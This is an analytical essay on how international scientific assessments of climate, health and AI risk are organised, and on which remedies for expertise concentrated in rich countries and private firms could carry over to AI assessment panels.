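# How AI expertise differs from climate and health expertise, and which remedies still work for AI risk assessment

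## How climate, health and AI risks are assessed

A scientific assessment is a structured review in which appointed experts tell governments what is known about a risk. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a standing body, has done this work for climate change since 1988. Health authorities rely on systematic reviews and on the guideline groups of the World Health Organization (WHO). The first full international assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) was published in January 2025, and the United Nations appointed a scientific panel on AI in February 2026. In all three fields, most of the leading experts work in a handful of countries, while the risks affect people everywhere. Climate and health bodies have spent decades trying to compensate for this imbalance. How many of their remedies would also work for AI depends on how closely AI resembles the older fields.

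Assessment is easy to confuse with research and regulation. Researchers produce new findings by, for example, drilling an ice core, running a drug trial, or testing whether an AI model would help a novice make a pathogen. Assessors read the published research and judge how strong the evidence is and where it conflicts. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, notes in its guide to the IPCC that the panel does no new research, though IPCC authors who spot a gap in the literature sometimes go on to fill it themselves. Regulators make binding decisions, such as licensing a medicine or fining a company, which assessors have no power to do. An IPCC author may write that a carbon tax would cut emissions by a certain amount, but parliaments decide whether to levy one.

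### The climate panel, step by step

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC, which now has 195 member states. Its three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of warming and adaptation to them, and ways to cut emissions. Each group writes one long report per cycle, and a shorter Synthesis Report then combines their findings.

Work on an IPCC report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. The member governments settle the outline, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the Bureau, a group of scientists whom governments elect to lead the cycle, chooses among them. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, the Bureau may also consider people it knows through their publications, and it tries to balance disciplines, regions, men and women, and new and experienced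 authors. For the seventh report, now under way, the IPCC appointed 664 experts from 111 countries out of 3,771 nominees. Authors volunteer their time. The IPCC (2024) accepts experts from industry on author teams, and a conflict-of-interest policy covers everyone.

The authors assess existing literature. They prioritize peer-reviewed papers but may use government and company reports, provided they check the quality themselves. They attach a standard phrase such as "high confidence" to each main finding, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees.

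Any expert with relevant knowledge may sign up to review the first draft of an IPCC report. The authors revise it, draft a Summary for Policymakers, and send the revised report and the summary to experts and governments at the same time. Governments then comment once more, on the summary alone. Authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers with the final report. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 review comments on the sixth report, fewer than 14,000 of them from the last government round.

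The process ends with a plenary session, where government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line, with the authors in the room, until they agree on the wording. The IPCC calls this "approval". The delegates' wording has to stay consistent with the underlying chapters. Delegates go through the Synthesis Report section by section. Governments give the long chapters only "acceptance", which means they agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without debating its sentences. Under the IPCC's rules (2024), authors may afterwards change a chapter only to fix small errors or to make it consistent with the approved summary.

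A full IPCC assessment cycle takes five to seven years. The sixth cycle ended in March 2023, but its volume on physical science came out in August 2021, so anyone who consults that volume in December 2026 relies on literature more than five years old. The assessment lag is the time between the latest evidence in a report and a reader's use of it.

The IPCC had planned to publish the main reports of its seventh cycle from mid-2028 and the synthesis by late 2029, but governments have not agreed on the dates. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), they settled the 2027 budget on 4 December 2026 and postponed talks on the timeline to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. They still disagree on whether all three working-group reports should be ready for a stocktake of climate action that ends in 2028.

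### How health bodies weigh evidence

Health assessment has a different tradition, built on the systematic review. Before they start, reviewers choose a narrow question, such as whether a drug lowers deaths in a particular group of patients compared with the usual treatment, and write down their method. They then search the databases for every relevant study, discard those that fail the stated criteria, and rate the rest for bias. If the studies are similar enough, they pool the results into a single estimate. This process makes it hard for reviewers to pick the studies they like, and it lets another team repeat the work.

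When WHO writes a guideline, it commissions such reviews and gives them to a guideline development group, a panel of outside specialists, health workers and people with the disease from several regions. Members declare their interests, grade the certainty of the evidence from high to very low, weigh benefits against harms and costs, and then make recommendations. This goes further than the IPCC, whose authors lay out options without recommending any. Governments do not approve the text line by line, though each health ministry decides whether to follow it.

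Health assessment has begun to draw on climate assessment. In *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell studied the IPCC for lessons that could guide a new panel on antimicrobial resistance, the growing ability of microbes to survive the drugs used against them. They identified two questions for the panel's designers to consider early: how to get governments to act on the findings, and how to let low- and middle-income countries take part meaningfully.

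### Concentrated expertise and the remedies for it

Expertise is concentrated when a few rich countries have most of the specialists, money and equipment. In climate science, the scarce equipment includes the supercomputers that run global models; in health, it includes the laboratories and trial networks that test new drugs. Researchers elsewhere often supply field sites, patients or samples for studies that others design and publish. IPCC author teams have become more balanced, with the share of authors from developing countries and economies in transition rising from 44% for the sixth report to 51% for the seventh. But Carbon Brief counted 59 authors from the United Kingdom and 55 from the United States in the new teams, together about one in six of the total, with the rest spread across more than a hundred other countries. Splitting seats evenly also does not change the literature that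 the teams have to assess.

A remedy here means a measure that climate or health bodies have tried in order to offset this concentration. There are eight main ones.

| Remedy | Field | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Panel seats | Climate, health | Selectors reserve or balance places by region and level of income |
| Travel funds | Climate, health | Donors pay for experts from poorer countries to attend meetings |
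| Government approval | Climate | Every member government has a say in the wording of the summary |
| Training | Climate, health | Early-career scientists from poorer countries learn by working with expert teams |
| Fair-authorship codes | Health | Journals and funders press visiting researchers to include and credit local ones |
| Trial-data disclosure | Health | Laws and journal rules require companies to register drug trials and report results |
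| Living reviews | Health | Reviewers update a review continually as new studies appear |
| Sample-and-benefit agreements | Health | Countries that share virus samples receive vaccines, medicines or money in return |

Some of these are recent and small. *Global Climate Excellence*, from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste that works with scientists from developing countries, describes a training scheme attached to the seventh IPCC report. The scheme places 57 early-career scientists from developing and transition economies with the chapter teams, mainly to provide technical and coordination support. Some of the eight remedies were first created for problems other than geography. Disclosure rules were introduced because drug companies could withhold unfavourable trial results, and living reviews because ordinary reviews went out of date. Both problems are worse with AI.

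### Frontier models and the two AI assessments

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training. Its developer feeds it large amounts of data and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it performs well. General-purpose models can do many tasks, including writing, programming and analysing images. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier developer is a company or institute that trains frontier models, and its host country is the country with jurisdiction over its headquarters and main operations.

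How closely outsiders can study an AI model depends on their access to it. Black-box access only lets them send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access also lets them inspect the model's parameters and computations. Many frontier developers sell black-box access and keep white-box access for their own staff. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

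Two international bodies now assess AI. The older one produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report, and the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, provide the secretariat. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026, with shorter updates in between.

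More than 30 people write the report. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to a group of senior researchers, to civil-society groups and companies, including frontier developers, and to an Expert Advisory Panel. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the panel's members. The published list of nominators includes China, India, Kenya and the European Union, but not the United States. The panel gives only technical feedback. The writers have full discretion over the content, including which comments to adopt, and make no policy recommendations.

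The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, sets the rules for the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may be a UN employee, and all must disclose conflicts of interest before and after appointment. The Assembly limited the panel to non-military matters, which excludes AI weapons. It also invited governments, companies and foundations to pay for travel from developing countries, provided they disclose their contributions publicly.

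The present members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Their term runs from February 2026 to February 2029 (Minkara, 2026). One co-chair has to come from a developed country and one from a developing country; the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The UN panel's members first met in March 2026. By July they had held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, and had finished their *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). They declared broad agreement with the text without each endorsing every point. They must give governments a summary report every year, with briefs on particular themes as needed. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

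Governments nominate or appoint the experts for both bodies but, unlike in the IPCC's plenary, leave the wording to them. This is a large part of why the UN panel could publish within four months of its first meeting. Bengio is involved in both bodies, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf also sit on the UN panel and advise the *International AI Safety Report*. To limit duplication, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report's second edition to risks that arise at the frontier and left broader concerns such as bias and privacy to others, including the UN panel. This division is similar to the two-report arrangement that some researchers had proposed earlier.

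Both groups describe their task in terms of an evidence dilemma, in which policymakers must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late to act.

### Calls for an IPCC for AI

The idea of a climate-style panel for AI is older than either body. In June 2018 Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau, then leading France and Canada, announced plans for an International Panel on AI. Under its mandate, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, the panel would "produce reports and assessments" at its members' request. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) dates the mandate to December 2018. In the same month, *AI & Global Governance* (Miailhe, 2018) called for an intergovernmental panel on AI. A year later foraus (2019), a Swiss foreign-policy think tank, suggested the IPCC as a possible model, partly because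 nobody was monitoring and forecasting technical progress well enough.

The proposals that drew wide attention came in 2023, after chatbots had reached the general public. In May that year, Joseph Bak-Coleman, James Mickens and Zeynep Tufekci argued in *Nature* for an intergovernmental panel on digital technology as a whole. Their main reason, in the passage that the Berkman Klein Center reproduces in *Create an IPCC-like body to harness benefits and combat harms*, was transparency. A panel that represented UN member states could identify where researchers and regulators were learning too little about these technologies, and could push regulators to demand more openness and auditing. They wanted the panel to help make evidence public as well as summarise it, whereas the IPCC has seldom had difficulty getting access to the evidence it uses.

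In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI and named the IPCC as one possible model. The group included academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They argued that some AI risks may call for international action before they materialise, and that governments will struggle to prepare while experts cannot agree even roughly on where the technology is going. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, an essay on the website of DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, argues similarly that lawmakers need to understand AI before they regulate it, and that an independent body of experts could tell them what it can do now and what is likely to come.

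Ho and colleagues were not sure their proposal would work. They pointed out that a recent IPCC report had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, whereas research on the risks of advanced AI was still sparse. Without an established discipline behind them, experts nominated by governments might give in to political pressure, and broad representation might make agreement harder to reach. They also thought that lighter, less official panels might suit such a fast-moving field better. The research base has grown since 2023, but the concern about speed is, if anything, more pressing now.

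AI differs from climate and health in four ways. Many of the leading experts on frontier models work for private firms, while most climate scientists work in universities and public institutes. Companies own the systems that assessors need to study and largely decide who may look inside them. The field changes within months, too fast for an IPCC cycle or an annual report to keep up. Few countries host frontier developers, so most governments have little direct authority over the firms whose models their citizens use.

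## When a difference between fields defeats a borrowed remedy

A difference between AI and the older fields matters to a borrowed remedy when it removes or damages something the remedy needs. The four differences therefore do not by themselves settle whether a climate or health remedy will work for AI. Climate science and medicine also differ in many ways, yet both use travel funds and training schemes. To find the differences that matter, called disanalogies, one must first know how the remedy worked. Philosophers who study analogy and social scientists who study borrowed policies give similar advice on where to look for them.

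### Arguments from analogy

An argument from analogy starts from known similarities between two things and concludes that they are alike in another way. The better-known thing is the source and the other is the target. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought it reasonable to suppose that other planets might be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons. People argue in the same way when they say that AI should have its own IPCC because, like climate change, it is a global risk. Here climate is the source and AI is the target.

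In 1921, John Maynard Keynes sorted the facts in arguments by analogy into three groups, an idea the philosopher Mary Hesse developed in the 1960s. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target, and the conclusion always comes from this group. Between climate and AI, the concentration of experts in a few countries is a known similarity, and company ownership of the models is a known difference. Whether governments would act on an AI panel's findings, as they sometimes have on the IPCC's, is still unknown and so belongs to the neutral analogy.

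Counting the similarities and subtracting the differences is an unreliable way to judge an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today. But ancient Mars was more likely to have supported life, because cold makes life harder.

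Hesse therefore looked at how the facts within each field are related. She required the shared features to be causally linked, in the source, to the feature that the argument carries over to the target. She also ruled out any analogy in which the target lacks an essential property of the source. For example, physicists had modelled heat on the flow of a fluid, and the theory of fluid flow depends on the fluid being conserved. Hesse held that the analogy was no longer acceptable once they found that heat is not conserved. Her critics reply that a property can be essential to one conclusion and irrelevant to another, so nobody can say which differences are essential before knowing what the analogy is for.

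Paul Bartha, another philosopher, built this point into his 2010 account. He requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the further feature, and a reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. The second requirement fails if the connection relies on something that the target is known to lack, which Bartha calls a critical disanalogy. His method is to write out the connection before comparing anything. A mathematician might know that a square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and suspect something similar of cubes. The mathematician should then go back to the proof about squares and check which of its steps have a counterpart in three dimensions. For a policy, the equivalent of the proof is an account of what caused the result.

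An analogy that meets Bartha's requirements can still have a false conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes arguments that make a conclusion probable from those that make it worth investigating, and many analogies do only the second. A good analogy between fields is therefore a reason to try a borrowed remedy, though the remedy may still fail.

### Moving a policy to a new place

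Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, and Jeremy Hardie, an economist, address the policy version of this problem in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012). A good trial shows that a policy worked where researchers tested it. To predict that it will work elsewhere, one also needs to know that it can play the same causal role there and that its "support factors" are present. These are the other things the policy needs to have its effect, called supporting conditions here.

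One of their main examples is a nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which gave extra food to young children and advice to their mothers. Malnutrition fell there, but a similar project in Bangladesh had little effect. One explanation is that in many rural Bangladeshi households the men bought the food and the mother-in-law decided who ate what, so the advice went to women who could not act on it. Mothers in Tamil Nadu had enough say over food to act on the advice, and nobody there had needed to list this as a condition for the project to work.

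Expanding a remedy can also exhaust the supply of something it needs to work. In a Tennessee experiment in the 1980s, pupils in smaller classes learned more. When California cut class sizes statewide in 1996, it suddenly needed thousands of extra teachers and classrooms. Schools hired many people without full qualifications and took over rooms used for other purposes, and the gains were disappointing.

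In *What Is Lesson-Drawing?* (1991), the political scientist Richard Rose argued that officials who admire a foreign programme should first build a simple model of how it produces its results, then estimate what would happen if they ran it at home. Rose noted that besides copying or rejecting the programme, they can adjust it to local circumstances, combine parts of several programmes, or use it only as inspiration for a new one. If a field lacks a condition that a borrowed remedy depends on, that may therefore be a reason to redesign the remedy before giving up on it.

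### The three-step test

Together, this advice gives a test for any remedy that someone proposes to move from one field to another.

1. Name the mechanism by which the remedy worked in its original field.
2. List its supporting conditions.
3. Check each condition in the new field.

Travel funds, for example, cover the fare and hotel of an expert whose employer cannot pay, so that the expert can take part in a meeting. This helps only if the organisers have invited the expert, cost is what keeps the expert away, and the work gets done at the meeting.

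A difference between two fields can affect a remedy in four ways. It may be irrelevant. Paying an expert's air fare, for example, works the same way whether the expert studies clouds or bacteria. It may weaken the remedy, as when panel members do most of their drafting between meetings, while a grant-holder is back at a university with a poor library. It may defeat the remedy, as when a closed circle of staff settles everything before the expert arrives. Or it may make the remedy easier. A panel that meets mostly online, as the UN panel on AI did in its first months, needs to pay far fewer fares.

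The last difference also has a drawback. Hughes and colleagues report that when IPCC authors moved their meetings online during the COVID-19 pandemic, poor internet connections shut some authors in developing countries out of the work. The same change can help one remedy and harm another, so the test has to be applied to each remedy separately.

### From climate to antimicrobial resistance

The new panel on antimicrobial resistance is a good case for trying the test, because its designers looked closely at the IPCC and AI plays no part in the problem. UN member states called for the panel in a 2024 political declaration and wanted it in place in 2025, but it launched in December 2026, according to Adebowale-Tambe's *WHO, FAO, others launch independent scientific panel to tackle antimicrobial resistance* (2026). Global Strategy Lab's *Help shape the future of global AMR evidence and policy!*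 (2026) lists the four founders as WHO, the UN's food and environment agencies, and the World Organisation for Animal Health.

Hannah Hughes, a political scientist, had been studying the IPCC since 2008, and she and her colleagues could draw on that research. It included more than 40 interviews, a survey of authors, an analysis of who publishes with whom, and observation of IPCC plenaries and UN climate talks. For the resistance panel, the team invited 28 people who had worked in the IPCC or studied it, and 14 took part in roundtables or interviews. The team then presented its draft at a workshop in Lagos in April 2025. This is good evidence about how the IPCC works from the inside, but weaker evidence about which features caused its influence, because the team had no similar climate panel without those features to compare it with.

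#### Getting governments to use the findings

Hughes and colleagues attribute much of the uptake of IPCC reports to governments' role in the panel's work. Officials who must comment on drafts learn the science by doing so and come to feel that the result is partly theirs. When their governments then negotiate under the UN climate convention, they start from findings they have already approved. Since the Paris Agreement of 2015, the reports have also been a formal input to the stocktake of climate action held every five years.

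This mechanism works only if governments are the ones who act on the findings and have a forum where they use them. Each government also needs somebody with the time and standing to organise the reading. Even the IPCC is short of such people. About 120 of its 195 member governments attend a typical plenary, and only around 40 take an active part in decisions. Most of its national contact points work in environment ministries, climate departments or weather services, and some have nobody to help them.

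The remedy still works for antimicrobial resistance, but less well. The first condition holds only partly, because governments can restrict the sale of antibiotics but doctors, vets and farmers decide how to use them. Hughes and colleagues leave the panel's designers to decide whether governments are the main users of its reports and whether it should be intergovernmental. They also warn that the choice of parent body affects which ministry takes charge in each country. Having four parent bodies should help the panel reach health, farming and environment officials, but it may leave unclear which of them is responsible.

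The stocktake is harder to borrow, because a panel cannot inform a treaty review that does not exist. *Antimicrobial resistance in humans, livestock and the wider environment* (2015) pointed out that governments had agreed targets for carbon emissions but none for antimicrobial use, and that the evidence for setting such targets was also missing. In the 2024 declaration, governments filled part of the gap by promising to cut deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10% by 2030, from 4.95 million in 2019. Ruckert, Hoffman and colleagues (2025), in *Intergovernmental or fully independent?*, want the panel to become the recognised judge of progress towards such targets. If governments accept it in that role, they will have supplied some of what was missing, although a declaration binds them less than a treaty and a target for deaths does not specify how much medicine a farmer should use.

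#### Bringing in experts from poorer countries

The IPCC pays for travel from a trust fund, but Hughes and colleagues found that this removes only some of the barriers facing participants from developing countries. Many experts are never nominated. For the fourth IPCC report, about half of the contact points in developing countries nominated any authors, compared with more than 90% in developed countries. Some of the experts who were chosen lacked access to the journals they had to review. Senior authors from rich countries often had a paid assistant to collect the literature, while their counterparts elsewhere had none, and some dropped out as the workload grew. Their names stayed on the chapters, so a list of authors can overstate how many people did the writing. Government delegates on travel grants sometimes missed the final bargaining because they had to fly home before a session that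 ran late had ended.

These obstacles come from employers, libraries and ministries, not from anything particular to climate, so a microbiologist in the same country will meet most of them. A resistance panel that pays for flights and little else should therefore expect the same partial success. The shortfall would matter more for resistance, because people in poorer countries suffer most from it and the evidence on some of the groups at greatest risk is thin.

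#### Speed and independence

Ruckert and colleagues argue that evidence on resistance is growing too quickly for the IPCC's timetable, in which reports take several years, and they propose living reviews instead. The job is easier in this field because a panel could build on the strict protocols health researchers already have for systematic reviews and on existing databases that track resistance in people and animals.

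A panel that publishes quick briefs may be easier for governments to dismiss, however. The Center for Global Development's *The AMR Panel Playbook*, which draws together seven papers on that panel's design, connects the IPCC's authority with its slowness. The IPCC's long process involves governments at each stage, which makes the result hard for them to dismiss. A designer who changes one part of a borrowed remedy has to recheck the list of conditions to see what else depended on that part.

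Designers disagree most about the role of governments. Ruckert and colleagues compare two models. In an intergovernmental panel, member states would provide money and political backing from the start, but they might interfere and could take a long time to agree on the panel. A fully independent panel could begin without such agreement, but it might struggle for funds and governments might ignore it. In either case, the group wants the politics of selecting experts kept separate from the review of evidence, and the panel protected from companies with a stake in the findings. United Nations University's *The Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026) lists this balance between independence and relevance among the panel's main design problems, and the Center for Global Development concludes that no design can avoid it entirely. People in the field also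 do not all want the same things. For *Understanding different stakeholders' priorities for an independent panel on evidence for action*, Khan, Akinyele and colleagues (2025) consulted 60 of them, from human, animal and environmental health, industry and civil society.

At the roundtables of Hughes and colleagues, Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC, proposed that governments could approve the outline and comment on drafts but leave the last word to the authors. The test helps here because the proposal separates government involvement into parts. A panel that drops line-by-line approval would lose little if officials come to own a report mainly by reading and commenting on it, but a lot if ownership comes from the final bargaining. Nobody has tested which is true, though research could answer the question.

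### Does every field stand alone?

Some people will reject borrowing remedies from other fields because they think every field is unique, so experience in one is no guide to another. The philosopher John Norton's work gives them some support. He denies that any general rule makes arguments from analogy valid. In his view, each one rests on particular facts about the two things compared, which people have to establish case by case.

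Norton's own examples show why some remedies may still transfer. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. He knew that mountain tops on Earth catch the sun before the valleys do, so he concluded that the moon has mountains and estimated their height. The moon is unlike Earth in most respects, but the argument worked because light and shadow behave the same way in both places. Likewise, a remedy can move between two very different fields if the few facts it depends on are the same in both. The third step of the test is to look for those facts.

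The objection exposes a real limit of the three-step test, which gives little guidance when nobody is sure why a remedy worked. Norton's approach has a similar limit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when nobody is sure what the two cases have in common. Someone who credits the IPCC's influence to government approval will list different conditions from someone who credits the reputation of its scientists. It makes sense to run the test on both accounts, and to trust the remedy more if it passes on either. There may also be conditions that nobody has thought of, as in Bangladesh, which is a good reason to start small where possible.

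### Matching AI one trait at a time

AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) raises a different objection, that it is a mistake to search for one field that resembles AI. It argues that AI risk has four traits that no other single field of risk management combines, but that each trait has a good match in at least one of them.

| Trait of AI risk | Field to learn from | What to borrow |
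|---|---|---|
| It changes quickly | Finance | A named owner for each type of risk, with all owners meeting regularly as a committee |
| It often involves an adversary | Cybersecurity | Separate analysis of the attacker and of the defences |
| It is broad | Management of large companies | Internal auditors plus auditors from outside |
| It falls on society | Environmental protection | Assessments that combine many kinds of harm and evidence |

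The proposal is right that AI need not resemble any one field overall, and Bartha would agree. It also widens the search for remedies, since someone who thinks only of climate would never look at how banks organise a risk committee. But most of its advice is for AI developers managing their own risks, and they can already inspect their own models. An international panel that borrowed the same techniques could not count on that access.

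A technique chosen to fit one trait still has to cope with the other three. A bank's risk committee reacts quickly partly because the bank will lose its own money if it is slow. When an AI model helps someone make a weapon, most of the harm falls on outsiders, which is the article's fourth trait, so a developer's committee has less reason to hurry. Environmental assessment was chosen because it deals with harm to society, but weighing many kinds of evidence takes time, and the article advises against borrowing from industries where change is slow. Outside audit copes better, because a second group with different skills can catch what the first one missed, even when the risks are broad and some of them come from adversaries. But the auditors have to keep up with new models, and the company has to give them access.

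## Experts employed by private firms

Auditors can ask a company for access to its models, but the people who understand those models best may already work there. People often describe this by saying that AI expertise is concentrated in industry, which can mean that companies employ most of the experts, pay for most of the research, or build the leading models. On current figures, only the last of these is clearly true.

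### Who employs, funds and builds

The best-known employment figure covers new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share who took jobs in industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022. By 2024 it had fallen to about 63%, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in some other situation are left out, the share fell from a peak of 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024. It fell because universities hired more of the new PhDs, 145 in 2024 compared with 79 in 2022, while the number hired by companies barely changed, from 280 to 288. Stanford HAI sees this as a challenge to talk of a "brain drain".

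These figures cover a few hundred people a year, at the start of their careers, in two countries. They do not show where senior researchers work or where Chinese graduates go. A new lecturer may also know machine learning well without knowing anything about how OpenAI trained its latest model.

University researchers still write most AI papers. Stanford HAI found that, of the 2024 AI publications whose sector was known, 68% came from academia, 12% from government and 11.5% from industry. Companies working without university partners produced 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 of 2024. Their share of notable models grew over the same period, so they may be publishing less of what they know, or more of it jointly with universities.

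Few papers at leading AI conferences acknowledge direct company funding. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the funders acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten of these conferences. From 2018 to 2022, 10% of papers acknowledged industry funding, 51% acknowledged public or non-profit funding, and the rest acknowledged none. Industry's share rose to 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022.

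The 10% is a lower limit, because a company that pays its own staff to write a paper has no grant to acknowledge, and much of what it spends never leads to a paper. The data also stop in 2022, just as chatbots were reaching the public. Broader measures give much higher numbers. An earlier study cited by Gnewuch and Ruas found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Company-funded papers were also more likely to be highly cited, at 12%, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none.

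Industry's lead is clearest in building models. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a list of notable models, chosen for their performance, historical importance or citations. Of the 95 models on the list for 2025, Stanford HAI attributes 87 (91.6%) to industry, five to companies and universities working together, one to a university and two to others. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), universities' share of large-scale models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023.

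An assessment body can therefore find plenty of people outside industry who understand bias, labour markets, statistics or the general methods of machine learning, but it will struggle to find outsiders who have trained a frontier model or seen a developer's unpublished test results. Knowledge from this kind of work or access is a small part of AI expertise, but it is relevant to some of the questions governments most want answered.

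### What a panel loses and what it risks

A panel that excludes industry experts loses people with direct experience of frontier models, but including them brings in their conflicts of interest. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a paper on language-processing AI research, uses a definition from Davis and Stark. A person has a conflict of interest when someone else relies on their judgement and they have a special interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable. The definition covers loyalties and emotions as well as money, and it does not require the person to have judged badly. An AI company employee on an international panel owes governments an honest opinion about risk, but strict regulation could reduce their salary and the value of any shares they hold.

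*How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, notes that the IPCC and similar bodies rely mostly on public and academic research to keep their assessments objective. In AI, by contrast, companies lead development and control much of the data on the technology's effects. The article concludes that assessors therefore have to include companies without giving them undue influence over the findings.

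The contrast with climate science is right about the evidence but can mislead about the experts, because the IPCC does accept authors from industry. It can be selective about them because a team that turns away an oil company's scientist can usually find a university scientist who has worked with the same data.

A company's employees also can't always tell a panel what they know. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that scientists at technology companies generally sign extensive non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. An employee on a panel can explain how developers usually test models and can spot a naive claim in a draft, but may have to withhold an unpublished test result even if it is the most important fact. A panel can therefore take on a conflict of interest without getting the information that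 seemed to justify it.

### From exclusion to review

The *International AI Safety Report* has tried both excluding and seeking input from private companies. In a note in the interim report of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) explained that the team had excluded input from private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. He also called for companies to submit evidence for the next edition, saying that they had driven most of the recent advances and were active in research on assessing and reducing risk.

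The exclusion was partial. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) mentions senior advisers from industry, which seems to contradict Bengio's note. The contributor list resolves most of this apparent contradiction, because it lists no frontier developer as a senior adviser's employer, though Pascale Fung advised the team before she took a job at Meta. The advisory panel, whose members governments nominated, did include Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Group. The writers kept companies from commenting as companies but cited plenty of their research, which shaped the report and is marked with an asterisk in the list of references.

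By the February 2026 edition, companies had gone from having no formal role to being able to comment on the text, though they still did not write it. Bengio and colleagues list 18 industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, alongside 30 civil-society organisations. None of the writers lists a frontier developer as an employer.

Outsiders cannot tell how much the companies' comments changed the report, but it clearly depends heavily on evidence that companies choose to release. For example, it records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It also draws on developers' security analyses to describe how attackers use AI. Excluding industry reviewers would not have reduced the writers' reliance on these sources.

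### How honest research can still mislead

A panel might hope to solve the problem by choosing people of good character. Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain why that is not enough. Their main example is what they call industrial selection, which works in four steps:

1. Scientists who study a product differ in their methods and hunches, and some methods are more likely than others to find harm.
2. A company funds the scientists whose approach tends to favour its product, and leaves them to work as they please.
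3. With more money, they publish more, train more students and win promotion.
4. They become editors and reviewers, and their methods become the normal ones.

Suppose 20 scientists study whether a chatbot harms teenagers, and half of them use a method that rarely detects harm. Each can write one paper a year. If funding from the chatbot's maker lets the ten who use that method write three papers each, they will produce 30 of the year's 40 papers. Someone who reviews the field will find that three-quarters of the studies are reassuring, although the scientists are still evenly split and nobody has faked a result. Something similar happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats, where manufacturers funded and promoted only scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective.

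Choices within a study can have the same effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta used a looser 10% threshold in a study of its platform's benefits to well-being. In work on possible political harms, Meta's researchers and their academic partners used a stricter test that corrected for the number of comparisons. One result, a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, had a value of 1.5% before correction and 7.6% after, so the team reported no significant effect, though the result would have passed the 10% threshold. The complaint is that the standard varied with the kind of finding, not that the team corrected for many comparisons, which is good practice.

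Companies can also fund sound research on questions other than the harm their products may do. Coca-Cola funded studies of the link between inactivity and obesity. The link is real, but focusing on it draws attention away from sugar. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see a parallel in technology companies' support for research on how users spread misinformation rather than on how platforms recommend it.

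Registering a study's methods in advance does not always prevent misleading results. Before the 2020 US election, Meta and a group of academics publicly committed to their hypotheses and analyses. It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content on its platforms during the study. The academics could have followed their plan and still measured platforms with unusually little harmful content.

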